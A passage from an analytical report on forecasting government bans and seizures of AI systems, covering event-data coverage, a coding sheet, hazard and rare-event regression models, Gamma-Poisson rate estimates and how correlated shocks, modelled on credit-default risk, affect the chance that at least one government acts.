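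Press coverage is uneven, so a missing record can mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. Ten countries, led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, account for 51.7% of GDELT's events, according to Hong and colleagues. El Ouadi and Beskow found that GDELT and Common Crawl's news archive shared only 5.4% of their source websites, though each had about 100 million articles for the same six months. A short block in a small country could easily appear in only one of these archives.

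Event data can miss secret orders even if it draws on more news sources. Digital Policy Alert might have no entry for the American directive if Anthropic had not made it public. Informal pressure is also hard to count. PLOVER's REQUEST type would fit the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, but governments often make such requests in private.

More news can also look like more events. If the 100,000 articles became 200,000 and the number of true events stayed at 20, false flags would rise from about 100 to about 200, and total flags would rise by 83%. Dividing by the number of articles doesn't solve this, because the rate of true events would then appear to halve. Counting only checked events and searching the same official sources every year works better.

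### A coding sheet for drastic AI actions

Each row of the sheet records one act by one government. The rows appear below as columns to fit the page. Acts in the same episode share an episode label.

| Field | American directive | Malaysian block |
|---|---|---|
| Act label | US-2026-1 | MY-2026-1 |
| Episode label | Fable-2026 | Grok-2026 |
| Issuing body | Commerce Department | Communications regulator |
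| Level of government | National | National |
| Target | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | xAI: Grok |
| Type by the order's text | Ban | Ban |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes |
| Who lost access | Foreign nationals under the order, everyone in practice | The public in Malaysia |
| Start and end | 12 June to 30 June 2026, partly lifted 26 June | January 2026, about two weeks |
| Shared trigger | None known | Sexualised images of real people |
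| Evidence that it copied an earlier act | None known | To be checked in official statements |
| Best evidence | Company statement, confirmed by a US official | Regulator's order |
| Date added to the sheet | Date of coding | Date of coding |

Near cases, such as threats and requests, should also get rows, with "none" as their type, so that a shift towards informal pressure would be visible in the data.

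The apparent trend depends on whether one counts acts or episodes. There were two known bans in 2023, none in 2024, one in 2025 and four so far in 2026, which looks like a rise. The corresponding episode counts are two, none, one and two. These counts also depend on how one groups the acts. Italy acted against Replika and ChatGPT within two months, through the same authority and under the same law. This report treats these as separate episodes because the companies and the immediate concerns differed, but a coder who merged them would get four episodes instead of five.

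Coders should therefore write down the grouping rule before they start, and at least two people should apply it independently. Clear definitions help a lot. The three doctoral students who coded Ma and colleagues' passages reached an average agreement of 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They should save a copy of every source. When Klimin went back in October 2026 to news articles from 2020 to 2025, only about a third of the web addresses yielded usable text after filtering. They should also log which countries' official sources they searched for each year, so that a zero for 2024 means someone looked and found nothing.

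The date of coding matters because counts for past years change when secret orders become public. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011), in *Racing Horses*, note that economic forecasters face the same problem when governments revise past growth figures. A fair test of a forecast made in December 2026 would give the model only the data coded by then, leaving out, for example, a 2025 order that became public in 2028.

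## How does a hazard model give each country a probability?

A hazard model gives each country a probability by comparing the few months in which governments acted with the many in which they did not. Political scientists use such models to forecast coups and civil wars. Only seven AI bans and no seizures are known, so a forecaster also has to use data from other kinds of event, and the estimated probabilities can depend heavily on which data they choose.

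### One row per country and month

The model uses a table with one row for each country in each month. Malaysia's row for January 2026 has a 1 in the outcome column because Malaysia blocked Grok that month, and Malaysia's other rows have a 0. The remaining columns hold predictors, which are facts about the country known before the month began. For the 193 UN members over the 48 months from December 2022 to November 2026, the table has 9,264 rows, seven of them with a 1 in the outcome column.

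Logistic regression then finds the coefficients, or weights, that best fit the table. Each row gets a score, which a formula turns into a probability between 0 and 1:

score = constant + (coefficient × predictor, added up over all predictors) + elapsed-time term

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The elapsed-time term, which makes this a hazard model, depends on how many months have passed since the country's last event, or since the start of the record if it has had none. In *Beyond Ordinary Logit* (1997), Beck, Katz and Tucker pointed out that a table of 0s and 1s by country and year is a record of how long countries go between events, and that researchers who ignore this can draw false conclusions. They reanalysed a study that had linked both trade and democracy to peace between pairs of countries. When they added elapsed time, the link between trade and the outbreak of conflict disappeared,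 but the link with democracy remained.

Beck and his co-authors used a separate yes-or-no variable for each possible elapsed time, which works badly when events are rare. A 48-month record needs up to 48 such variables, and seven bans can fall under at most seven of them. For each of the others, the outcome is always "no ban", so the best-fitting coefficient would be minus infinity, a problem called separation. Carter and Signorino (2010), in *Back to the Future*, found that separation could force researchers to drop up to 80% of the time variables in simulated data. They recommend using t, t² and t³ instead, where t is the elapsed time. These three terms let the hazard rise, fall, or do one and then the other.

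The forecaster also has to decide whether to keep a country in the data while its ban is in force. *Splitting it Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can leave out the later years of a civil war, since a war cannot break out where one is already under way, but keep every year for coups, which are over quickly. Chatbot bans fall between the two. Italy's order against DeepSeek has no revocation date, so leaving Italy out while the order stands would remove the country with the most bans. It makes more sense to keep Italy in, because it can still ban other systems.

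### Working through one country

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that the invented country of Arvenia will block a chatbot nationwide during 2027. Arvenia blocked one for two weeks in March 2026. The coefficients below are also invented.

| Predictor | Arvenia, January 2027 | Coefficient | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Regulator can block a service without a court order | Yes (1) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
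| Other apps blocked in the past five years | 2 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Serious AI incident in the past three months | No (0) | +1.5 | 0 |
| Months since the last chatbot block | 10 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| **Score** | | | **−5.7** |

A score of −5.7 gives a probability of about 0.33% for January. The hazard then drifts down to 0.27% by December, because the last block is further in the past. To get the probability for the year, the forecaster multiplies together the twelve chances of no block and subtracts the result from 1:

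yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₂)

The probability for 2027 is 3.5% if the year passes without a serious AI incident. If one happened in late March, the incident predictor would switch to 1 for April, May and June, raising April's hazard from 0.3% to 1.4% and the probability for the year to 6.6%.

In January, nobody knows whether there will be an incident during the year. A forecaster who puts the chance of one at 20% should average the probabilities with and without an incident, weighted by that chance, which gives about 4.1%. Predictors that change quickly are less useful for a yearly forecast than for a monthly one because the forecaster has to forecast them too.

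### Countries that cannot have the event

Ordinary duration models assume that every country will have the event eventually. *Splitting it Up* explains that if many countries never will, the estimated hazard is too high for those countries and too low for the rest. A split-population model deals with this by estimating both the probability that a country is at risk at all and its hazard if it is. The country's overall hazard is the product of the two.

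Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is at risk of blocking a chatbot, and that the hazard is 2% a month if it is. The overall hazard in the first month is 1%. Now suppose five years pass without a block. An at-risk country would have only a 30% chance of going that long without one, so the probability that this country is at risk falls to 23%, and its overall hazard falls to about 0.5% a month.

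Splitting the population this way is mainly useful when nobody can tell which countries are immune. Researchers who study the age at first pregnancy can simply leave men out of the data. For AI seizures, a forecaster can likewise leave out countries that have no AI developer within reach. Countries are harder to rule out for bans, because nearly every government can order internet providers to block a website, but in some countries the courts or public opinion might make a nationwide chatbot ban practically impossible. A split-population model could help identify those countries.

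A country can also stop being immune to seizure, for example when it gains its first important AI developer. A model that spread the risk evenly over all 193 UN members would not capture the resulting increase in risk.

### How the coup forecasters did it

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) describes a split-population model built for the US government's Political Instability Task Force. The model forecasts whether national leaders will gain or lose power by means that break their country's own rules, such as coups, revolts and assassinations. There were 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. The data had one row per country per month, for up to 168 countries, and 0.17% of the roughly 26,000 rows contained a change.

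The researchers used slow-moving facts, such as national income, in the part of the model that estimates whether a country is at risk. They used facts that change from month to month, such as the number of protests, in the part that estimates timing. Many of these monthly facts came from ICEWS, the machine-coded event database that closed in 2023.

Coups and popular revolts have different causes, so the team built seven small models instead of one large one, each with its own theme: leaders' characteristics, public discontent, global instability, protest, contagion from neighbouring countries, internal conflict and finance. They fitted each model to data up to December 2009, then used data from January 2010 to April 2012 to set each model's weight in a combined forecast. They gave more weight to models that were accurate and that made predictions the others did not.

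The contagion model received 68% of the weight and the internal-conflict model 29%, leaving about 3% for the other five. These weights come from a period that included the Arab Spring, when revolts spread from Tunisia to Egypt, Libya and Yemen. In a quieter period, the contagion model would probably have received less weight.

Some individual results are also odd. In the leadership model, leaders installed by foreign powers were less likely to be at risk. Beger and colleagues traced this mostly to a handful of leaders backed by the United States, such as Hamid Karzai in Afghanistan. With 45 events, a few cases can produce what looks like a general rule.

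For April to September 2014, the combined model gave Ukraine a 28% chance of an irregular leadership change, Bosnia and Herzegovina 19%, Yemen 10%, Egypt 7% and Thailand 6%. Most of the 20 highest-ranked countries were at 4% or less. But if leadership changes in the 20 countries were independent, the published figures would imply a probability of about 72% that at least one would occur in those six months. Because the small risks add up, leaving out Ukraine and Bosnia would lower that probability only to about 51%.

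Like irregular leadership changes, AI bans are a mixed group. Italy acted over privacy, three Asian governments over sexualised images, and the United States over national security. Separate models for each theme would make sense in principle, but there are only three events for privacy, three for sexualised images and one for national security.

### Predictors for AI

A model of drastic AI action could use at least five predictors. Only some of them have data that a forecaster could download today.

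| Predictor | Why it might matter | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to act without a court or parliament | Italy and the United States both acted within days | No ready-made dataset; someone would have to read each country's laws |
| Developers hosted | A government can seize only a developer within its reach | Good: Stanford HAI and Epoch AI both track notable models |
| Past blocking of apps | Shows that a government has the tools and is willing to use them | Partial: short blocks in small countries are easy to miss |
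| Independence of the regulator | Could raise or lower the hazard | Legal status is easy to look up, but independence in practice takes expert judgement |
| Recent AI incidents | Could trigger action, as with Grok | The OECD's monitor covers them, but its automatic labels are unreliable |

The effect of regulator independence is hard to guess. The Garante could ban ChatGPT without asking a minister, but an independent regulator can also refuse when a minister wants a ban. It is also unclear whether a country that hosts more AI developers is more likely to ban AI products. Its government might ban foreign rivals to protect its own AI companies, or it might avoid bans because other governments could retaliate.

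Predictors that work well on average can also mislead about a particular country. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* gave the United States a 2% chance of a coup attempt that year, much higher than for almost all other developed democracies, partly because some of its models used infant mortality, which is high in the United States for a rich country. This error did little harm to a ranking of 161 countries, but a similar one could ruin a forecast of AI seizures, because so few governments host an important developer and the United States hosts the most.

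Missing data can cause a similar problem. Predictive Heuristics lost about 30% of its country-years because a predictor was missing, and many of these were for newly independent countries in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were especially likely. A model of drastic government action on AI that dropped every country without good legal data might lose the governments most likely to issue a sudden ban.

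### Fitting a model to seven events

There are not enough AI bans to estimate five coefficients well. A model with seven bans and five predictors would have 1.4 bans per predictor. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, had about 29 episodes of instability per predictor. They found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, even after merging events less than five years apart in the same country, and used four predictors for the 117 episodes with usable data.

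Researchers could at least save work by collecting less data on the countries that did nothing. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that researchers can keep every event and only a random sample of the non-events, and that going beyond two to five non-events per event usually adds little. For AI bans, that could mean coding 42 rows (seven bans and 35 other country-months) instead of 9,264, which would make reading each country's laws much more practical.

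Bans would then make up 17% of the rows instead of 0.08%, so the forecaster has to correct the constant. King and Zeng's formula subtracts

ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of events in the full data and ȳ is their share in the sample. Here the correction is about 5.6. Without it, the model would give an average country about a 17% chance of a ban every month.

#### Do the standard corrections help?

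King and Zeng also found that ordinary logistic regression tends to give rare events too low a probability. In a simple case, they estimated that the model's constant is too low by roughly 0.5 divided by the number of events. This makes the odds (the chance of an event divided by the chance of none) about 1% too low with 45 events, 7% too low with seven, and almost 40% too low with one.

A common remedy is Firth's method, which King and Zeng found gives nearly the same answers as their own correction to the coefficients. It works as if the forecaster had added a little artificial data in which events and non-events are equally common. It also prevents infinite coefficients. But Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, showed that it makes the predicted probabilities too high on average. Their approximation for the average is

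(k + (p + 1)/2) ÷ (N + p + 1)

where k is the number of events, p the number of predictors and N the number of rows. With seven bans and five predictors, the model would predict about ten bans in the very data that contained seven. King and Zeng recommend a further adjustment for uncertainty, which would double the excess and bring the total to about thirteen. They accept this because they expect the individual probabilities to be closer to the truth.

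That tradeoff is a poor one for an at-least-one forecast, which depends on the total. Puhr and colleagues' simple fix is to keep Firth's coefficients for the predictors but recalculate the constant so that the predicted total is seven again.

#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each country's rate by combining its own record with the average for all countries. Italy issued three bans in four years, a rate of 0.75 a year, while Norway issued none. Few people would expect Italy to keep up that rate, or put Norway's chance at exactly zero. Partial pooling moves both estimates towards the average, and moves them further when a country's own record is short.

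For example, a forecaster could give the worldwide average of about 0.9% per country-year the same weight as ten years of a country's own history. Italy's estimated rate would then be about 0.22 bans a year and Norway's about 0.006. The ten years are only an illustration. With enough events, a forecaster could estimate from the data how much countries differ, and so how far to move each country's estimate toward the average, but seven bans, three of them Italian, are too few.

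### Estimating a rate from few events or none

A forecaster who needs only the probability that at least one government will take drastic action can treat the world as a single unit instead of modeling each country. The Gamma-Poisson method does this. It assumes that new episodes arrive independently at a steady but unknown rate of λ per year, so the chance of a year with no new episodes is e^(−λ).

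The forecaster starts with a prior, which states how plausible each value of λ is before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, makes each rate plausible in proportion to 1/√λ. Observing k episodes in T years then turns it into a gamma distribution with shape k + 0.5 and rate T. Averaging e^(−λ) over that distribution gives the chance of no episode next year, and subtracting it from 1 gives

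chance of at least one episode next year = 1 − (T ÷ (T + 1))^(k + 0.5)

The 0.5 has the same effect as observing half an extra episode. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the equivalent rule for coin flips, where the same prior adds half a head and half a tail.

Laplace's own rule, which is older and better known, puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one, or 17% after four years. But *Survival Times and Probabilities* points out that rules of this kind give different answers depending on the unit of time. Counting the same four years as 48 months raises the chance for the next twelve months to 19.7%, and smaller units bring it close to 20%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a modified rule to fix this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The Gamma-Poisson formula avoids the problem because it uses a rate per unit of time,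 so switching from years to months doesn't change the probability.

The table shows the chance of at least one episode next year, given four years of data, under four priors. The prior in the last row is based on a hypothetical reference class (a set of similar past cases) and is equivalent to observing half an episode in 20 years.

| Prior | 0 episodes in four years | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
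| Adds nothing | 0% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| Jeffreys (adds half an episode) | 11% | 28% | 54% | 90% |
| Every rate equally plausible (adds one episode) | 20% | 36% | 59% | 91% |
| Borrowed (adds half an episode and 20 years) | 2% | 6% | 13% | 35% |

With ten episodes, the first three priors give almost the same answer. With none, as is the case for known seizures of AI developers, their answers range from 0% to 20%. The borrowed prior still has a large effect after ten episodes because its 20 years outweigh the four years of actual data. If the reference class were badly chosen, correcting the forecast would take many more seizures.

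Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the possibility that governments will never seize an AI developer, however many years pass without a seizure. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative from 1932 that gives "never" a positive probability. A forecaster who starts with a 50% chance of "never" and uses Laplace's rule with yearly steps for the rest would put the chance of a seizure in the next year at about 3% after four quiet years, compared with 17% under Laplace's rule alone. This applies the idea of an immune group, from split-population models, to the whole world at once.

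The steady rate is a weak assumption. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, and governments give them much more attention, so a four-year average could be too low for 2027. The rate also depends on the start date. The release of ChatGPT is a fairer start date than Italy's Replika order in February 2023. Starting with that order and counting it would inflate the rate, because the forecaster would have chosen a date when an event was certain.

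The forecaster can also combine the hazard model with the Gamma-Poisson estimate. The hazard model divides the risk among countries, and the forecaster adjusts its constant until the expected number of events across all countries matches the Gamma-Poisson rate. This keeps the ranking of countries and relies less on the model's original constant, which is hard to estimate from seven events.

### Which other events could lend a rate?

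Expropriations of foreign companies seem a natural reference class for seizures, but their rate depends heavily on the decade. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 of them in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, or about 30 a year. At that rate, at least one a year would be almost certain. By the late 1980s, expropriations had become very rare. Dividing the 511 acts by the 76 countries would also exaggerate the risk per country, because the 76 include only countries that expropriated at least once.

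In both expropriation and an AI seizure, a government takes control of a valuable company despite the damage to its own reputation with investors. But the typical targets of expropriation were foreign-owned mines, oil fields and plantations, which could not leave the country. Most leading AI developers are domestic companies in the United States or China, and much of their value lies in staff who can resign and model weights that someone can copy. Wartime or emergency takeovers of domestic companies in rich countries would be a better reference class, although a forecaster would first have to count them carefully.

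Far more internet shutdowns than AI bans have been recorded. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than half of them in Myanmar and India. If all 54 were UN members, 28% of members would have had at least one that year, roughly thirty times the rate of AI bans per country-year. Governments shut down the internet the same way they block a chatbot, by giving an order to internet providers. But they often impose shutdowns during protests, elections or school exams, and many shutdowns cover only one region. The counts would therefore be more useful for predicting which countries are able and willing to block a chatbot than for estimating the rate of AI bans.

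Cryptocurrency bans resemble AI bans in that governments were reacting to a new technology that crosses borders, although cryptocurrency also threatens a government's control over money and chatbots do not. The number of bans depends heavily on the definition. Between 2018 and 2021, the US Library of Congress's count of countries with an absolute ban rose from eight to nine, while its count of those with an implicit ban, such as a rule against banks handling cryptocurrency, rose from 15 to 42. These increases may understate the number of new bans, because a country that lifts its ban cancels out one that imposes it.

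National bans on TikTok are probably the closest match for chatbot bans. In both cases, governments cut their populations off from a popular app over concerns such as harmful content, privacy or foreign influence, and several of the bans were temporary. At least eight governments, including those of India, Pakistan, Nepal and Albania, blocked TikTok nationwide for some period between 2020 and 2025. The rate of first blocks was about 0.7% per country-year. The comparable rate for AI is 0.65%, based on five governments in four years.

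The similar rates are partly luck. The TikTok figure covers one product from one company, while the AI figure covers every chatbot. A TikTok ban also mostly deprives people of entertainment, whereas blocking an AI system will become more disruptive as more businesses and public services depend on it. That could push the rate of AI bans below that of TikTok bans, but more capable systems could also give governments stronger reasons to act. The TikTok record cannot show which effect will be larger.

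## How do many national probabilities combine when governments face the same shocks?

The probability that at least one government acts depends on how likely each government is to act and how strongly their decisions are correlated. When one event alarms many governments at once, their actions tend to fall in the same years, which leaves more years with no action. For a fixed average probability per country, shared shocks therefore usually lower the probability that at least one government acts in a particular year. In the main example below, they lower it from 61% to 38%.

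### If governments decided independently

Suppose country i has probability pᵢ of blocking a chatbot nationwide during 2027. If countries decide independently, their probabilities combine in the same way as one country's monthly hazards do:

at-least-one probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) for short, where Π means "multiply over all countries". Take 190 countries, a round number close to the UN's 193 members. If each has a 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one block in 2027 is 61%. At 1% each it is 85%, and at 0.25% each it is 38%, so small errors in the national level matter a great deal.

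When every pᵢ is small, a simpler formula called the Poisson approximation gives nearly the same answer:

at-least-one probability ≈ 1 − e^(−λ), where λ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The sum λ is the expected number of countries that act. With 190 countries at 0.5% each, λ is 0.95 and the formula again gives 61%. The formula's result is always slightly too low, and the error grows when some countries have large probabilities. For the 20 countries that Beger and colleagues ranked highest for an irregular leadership change between April and September 2014, the formula gives 69% instead of 72%, mostly because Ukraine's probability was 28%.

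The expected number of events is easily confused with the chance of at least one. Beger and colleagues end their paper by remarking that if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain twenty times, it should rain at least once. The expected number of rainy days is one, but if the days are independent, the chance of at least one is only 64%, because some sets of twenty days will have two or three and others none. If the forecasts were instead for twenty neighbouring villages on the same afternoon, the chance of rain in at least one village could be little more than 5%.

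### A check against leadership changes

The list of coups, revolts and other irregular changes behind that forecast can be used to test the formula. It records 45 changes in 157 months, or about 1.72 every six months. If they occurred independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one somewhere in the world within six months would be 1 − e^(−1.72), or 82%.

At least one change occurred in 19 of the list's 26 half-years (73%), while the formula predicts about 21. Clustering would produce a shortfall like this, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in six. The busiest half-year, from March to August 2012, had at least six changes. Mali and Guinea-Bissau had two each, so part of that cluster came from repeated upheaval within a country rather than from shocks that several countries shared.

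The difference between a national and a worldwide forecast caused some confusion when Thailand's army seized power on 22 May 2014. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014) claimed the coup as a success for the team's model. A reader pointed out that the model had given Thailand only a 9% chance of an irregular change in the six-month period that included the coup (the later published version has 6%). Beger replied that 9% was about 50 times the base rate and that the team cared mainly about the ranking. But he used a monthly base rate, and Thailand's risk was only roughly nine times the six-month rate of about 1%. A coup in Thailand was still fairly unlikely, but anyone forecasting whether at least one country would have an irregular change in those six months would have expected one.

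### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even a forecaster who knows nothing about how countries influence each other can set limits:

largest pᵢ ≤ at-least-one probability ≤ sum of all pᵢ (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

The probability that at least one government acts in a given year lies between the largest of the national probabilities pᵢ and their sum. It can't be lower than the largest pᵢ because at least one government has acted whenever the likeliest one has, and it equals that value if the others act only in years when the likeliest one does. The sum is an upper limit because it counts a year more than once when several governments act, so it is exact only if no two ever act in the same year.

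If each of 190 countries has a 0.5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95%, depending on how the countries are linked. The national probabilities alone therefore do little to narrow the worldwide one. The lower limit is more useful when one country's probability is much higher than the rest. For Beger and colleagues' top 20, the chance of at least one leadership change in the six months had to be at least 28%, the probability for Ukraine alone, however the countries were linked.

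### Calm years and crisis years

A common shock is one cause, such as an AI accident, that raises the chance of action in many countries at once. To see its effect, suppose that 90% of years are calm, with a 0.2% chance of a chatbot block in each of the 190 countries. The other 10% are crisis years, in which each country's chance is 3.2%. Within any one year, countries still decide independently. Each country's average risk is the same as before:

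0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3.2% = 0.5%

The expected number of blocks is also unchanged, at 0.95 a year. But the chance of at least one block is 32% in a calm year and 99.8% in a crisis year, which averages to 38% instead of 61%.

| Countries that block a chatbot in a year | Chance if the risk is always 0.5% | Chance with calm and crisis years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 61.5% |
| One | 36.8% | 23.6% |
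| Two to four | 24.3% | 7.6% |
| Five or more | 0.3% | 7.3% |

When the risk varies between calm and crisis years instead of staying constant, years in which five or more countries act are about 25 times as likely. The expected number of blocks in a year equals the probability of at least one block multiplied by the average number of blocks in years that have any. That average is about 1.5 with a constant risk and about 2.5 with calm and crisis years. Since the expected number is 0.95 in both cases, the probability of at least one block must be lower with calm and crisis years.

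Very little dependence is enough to do this. In the example, the correlation between any two countries' decisions is only about 0.016, too small to detect by comparing their records. It still matters because 190 countries form almost 18,000 pairs.

The comparison holds the average risk fixed. Shared shocks lower the probability that at least one government acts only when that average already includes crisis years. If a forecaster had measured the 0.2% only in calm years, adding crises would raise the forecast from 32% to 38%.

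#### Why the probability falls

Jensen's inequality proves that the direction is no accident of these numbers. If p is each country's risk in a given year, the chance that nobody acts is

f(p) = (1 − p)¹⁹⁰

This curve is convex: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. (Its second derivative, 190 × 189 × (1 − p)¹⁸⁸, is positive.) The average of f(p) is therefore at least as large as f at the average p (Jensen's inequality). Here the average of f(p) is 0.615, while f(0.5%) is 0.386. So if p varies from year to year, years without action are more common than if p stayed at its average.

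Each country's risk is sixteen times as high in a crisis year as in a calm one, but the chance of at least one block can only about triple, because it cannot go above 100%.

The result also holds when countries' risks differ, as long as conditions that raise the risk in one country never lower it in another.

#### When shared causes raise the probability

If action by one government makes action by others less likely, the probability that at least one acts can instead be higher than it would be if they acted independently. The same effect appears in the price of contracts that pay out on the first default in a group of borrowers. GlobalCapital's *'Worst of' Default Swaps* explains that this price rises above the independent case if one company tends to do well when the rest of the market does badly. If two companies can never both default during the contract, the price is the sum of the prices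 for insuring each one separately, which is again the upper limit.

One government's AI ban could make others less likely if the developer responds by withdrawing the product everywhere. For example, Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 left other governments with no reason to block either model for about two weeks. This effect would spread actions out over more years. If each of 190 countries has a 0.5% chance of acting in a given year, it could raise the probability that at least one acts that year from 61%, the figure if countries act independently, to at most 95%. For chatbot blocks, it probably matters less than shared alarm, since most companies blocked in one country keep serving the others.

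### An error in the level moves every country

The mathematics is the same whether a forecaster is unsure of the general level of risk or expects crisis years. If a model's constant is too low, the model underestimates the risk in all 190 countries at once. *The Common Shock Model* (Meyers, 2021) applies this approach to insurance, linking losses from different lines of insurance through a common variation in the parameters of each line's loss model.

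Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that each country's true risk of blocking a chatbot is 0.2% every year, and a 10% chance that it is 3.2%. The correct method is to calculate the probability of at least one block at each risk level and then average the two results, weighting them 90% and 10%. This gives 38% for 2027, the same as in the example with calm and crisis years. Averaging the risks first gives 0.5% per country, and putting that into the formula would give 61%.

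The two cases differ over longer periods because a crisis ends, while an error in the estimated risk carries over from year to year. Over five years, the chance of at least one block is 99% with a constant risk of 0.5%, 91% if each year is independently calm or in crisis, and 87% if the risk is permanently at one of the two levels. If the level is permanent, a year without any block would almost rule out 3.2%, so the forecast for the following year would drop from 38% to 32%. If crises struck at random, the forecast would stay at 38% after a quiet year.

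The Gamma-Poisson method, which estimates a worldwide rate from a short record, already averages over possible levels of that rate. With three episodes in four years and the Jeffreys prior, the average rate is 0.875 a year. Putting that average into 1 − e^(−λ) gives a 58% chance of at least one new episode in the next year, while the Gamma-Poisson method gives 54% because it averages the probability over all possible rates. The difference would be larger with a vaguer prior or a shorter record.

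Country-level data can make this uncertainty easy to miss. Four years of records on 190 countries make 760 country-years, but they cover only four years of worldwide conditions. If none of those years had a serious AI crisis, data from more countries would not show how governments behave in one.

### Models from credit risk

Banks have the same problem with loans, because a recession can push many borrowers into default together. A bank that treats them as independent will badly misjudge its losses. The first-to-default swap is the contract closest to an at-least-one forecast. It is a form of insurance that pays out when the first company in a named group defaults, and then ends.

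Hull and White (2000), in *Valuing Credit Default Swaps II*, priced insurance against default by companies with a BBB credit rating. If there is no correlation between companies, the calculation uses the same product formula as for independent governments. Five years of cover on one company cost 1.94% of the insured sum per year. Cover on the first default among ten such companies cost 18.42% per year with no correlation, about 9.5 times as much, and 5.80% with a correlation of 0.8.

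The correlation in these models is between hidden scores, one for each company. The simplest version, which Hull and White (2004), in *Valuation of a CDO and an nth to Default CDS*, use as their base case, gives company i the score

xᵢ = a × M + √(1 − a²) × Zᵢ

M is a factor that all companies share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is company i's own luck. A lower score means an earlier default. A company defaults within the period if its score falls below a threshold chosen to match its individual default probability. The correlation between any two scores is a². For governments, M could stand for how much AI alarms the world that year, and Zᵢ for each country's domestic politics.

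The table shows Hull and White's prices for a group of ten companies, each with about a 1% chance of defaulting per year. The last column shows the same model applied to 190 governments.

| Correlation between scores | Yearly price of cover on the first of ten defaults | Yearly price of cover on the third default | Chance of at least one block in a year, 190 countries at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
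| 0 | 6.03% | 0.12% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 4.40% | 0.53% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 2.93% | 0.79% | 15% |

As correlation rises, insurance against the first default in a group of companies becomes cheaper, while insurance against the third becomes more expensive. The calm-and-crisis example showed the same pattern, with fewer years containing at least one block and more years containing many. The probability that at least one government acts falls faster than the price of first-default insurance because there are more governments than companies and each is less likely to act than a company is to default, so the group's probability depends more on having many separate chances.

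This model uses the correlation between scores, which is stronger than the correlation between the events they produce, so a forecaster should not enter an observed correlation between events. In Hull and White's earlier paper, a correlation of 0.2 between the scores of two BBB-rated companies gave a correlation of only 0.05 between their defaults over two years.

#### Do measured factors explain the clustering?

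A hazard model with good predictors captures some common shocks. If it includes recent AI incidents, for example, a major incident raises the estimated risk in every affected country. Once the model accounts for the incident, whether one country acts could be independent of whether the others do. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and most credit models assumed it.

In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested the assumption that defaults are independent once shared predictors are accounted for. They studied 2,770 American companies, which had 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. Their model estimated each company's risk from its finances, its share price, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the 26 years into periods of unequal length so that the model expected the same number of defaults in each. If the predictors had captured all the risk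 that companies shared, the number of defaults per period would have varied only by chance, with a variance about equal to the mean. When the periods were set so that the model expected ten defaults in each, the variance was 20.

Corporate defaults clustered more than the measured factors could explain. Adding industrial production growth to the model helped a little, but the excess clustering remained. Das and colleagues put the leftover correlation between scores at 0.01 to 0.04. They cite an estimate of 0.14 to 0.20 for the total correlation, before accounting for measured factors. This rough comparison suggests that the model had captured most of the correlation between companies.

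If each of 190 countries independently has a 0.5% chance of acting in a given year, the probability that at least one acts is 61%. A correlation of 0.01 to 0.04 left after accounting for known predictors would lower that to between 60% and 56%, and a total correlation of 0.14 to 0.20 would lower it to between 45% and 40%. Someone forecasting action on AI is probably closer to the second case, because a model fitted to seven bans has hardly any reliable predictors of what moves governments together.

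Researchers disagree about what causes the leftover clustering. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) added a hidden factor that affects all companies and drifts over time. They estimated that the average default rate was at least twice as high at the factor's high point as at its low point. Of the 1,813 companies in their data that were active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted within five years. That number was just below the 91st percentile of the distribution predicted by the model with the hidden factor, which is high but not extreme. Without the factor, the predicted probability of that many defaults would have been negligible.

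They also separated two ways the hidden factor links companies. The factor can change during the forecast period, as it would if a crisis arrived next spring, and the forecaster doesn't know its starting level. In their example, the two had similarly large effects on the estimated risk of very heavy losses. A forecaster who models future AI crises but treats today's level of risk as known could therefore miss much of the dependence among governments.

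Others doubt that any clustering needs explaining, and *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* disputes the result of Das and colleagues. But Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, find that observed and hidden factors together do not fully explain the clustering, and that one company's default directly harms others. Governments can also copy each other, which requires a different kind of model. Whether hidden shared factors or copying links governments, a forecaster who combines national probabilities as if nothing unmeasured linked them will probably overestimate the chance that at least one government acts in a single year.

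### Which shocks could move governments on AI?

Forecasters have decades of data on bond defaults, but for AI they have to list possible shocks and judge how many governments would take drastic action in response to each.

| Possible shock | Likeliest act | Governments it could move | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
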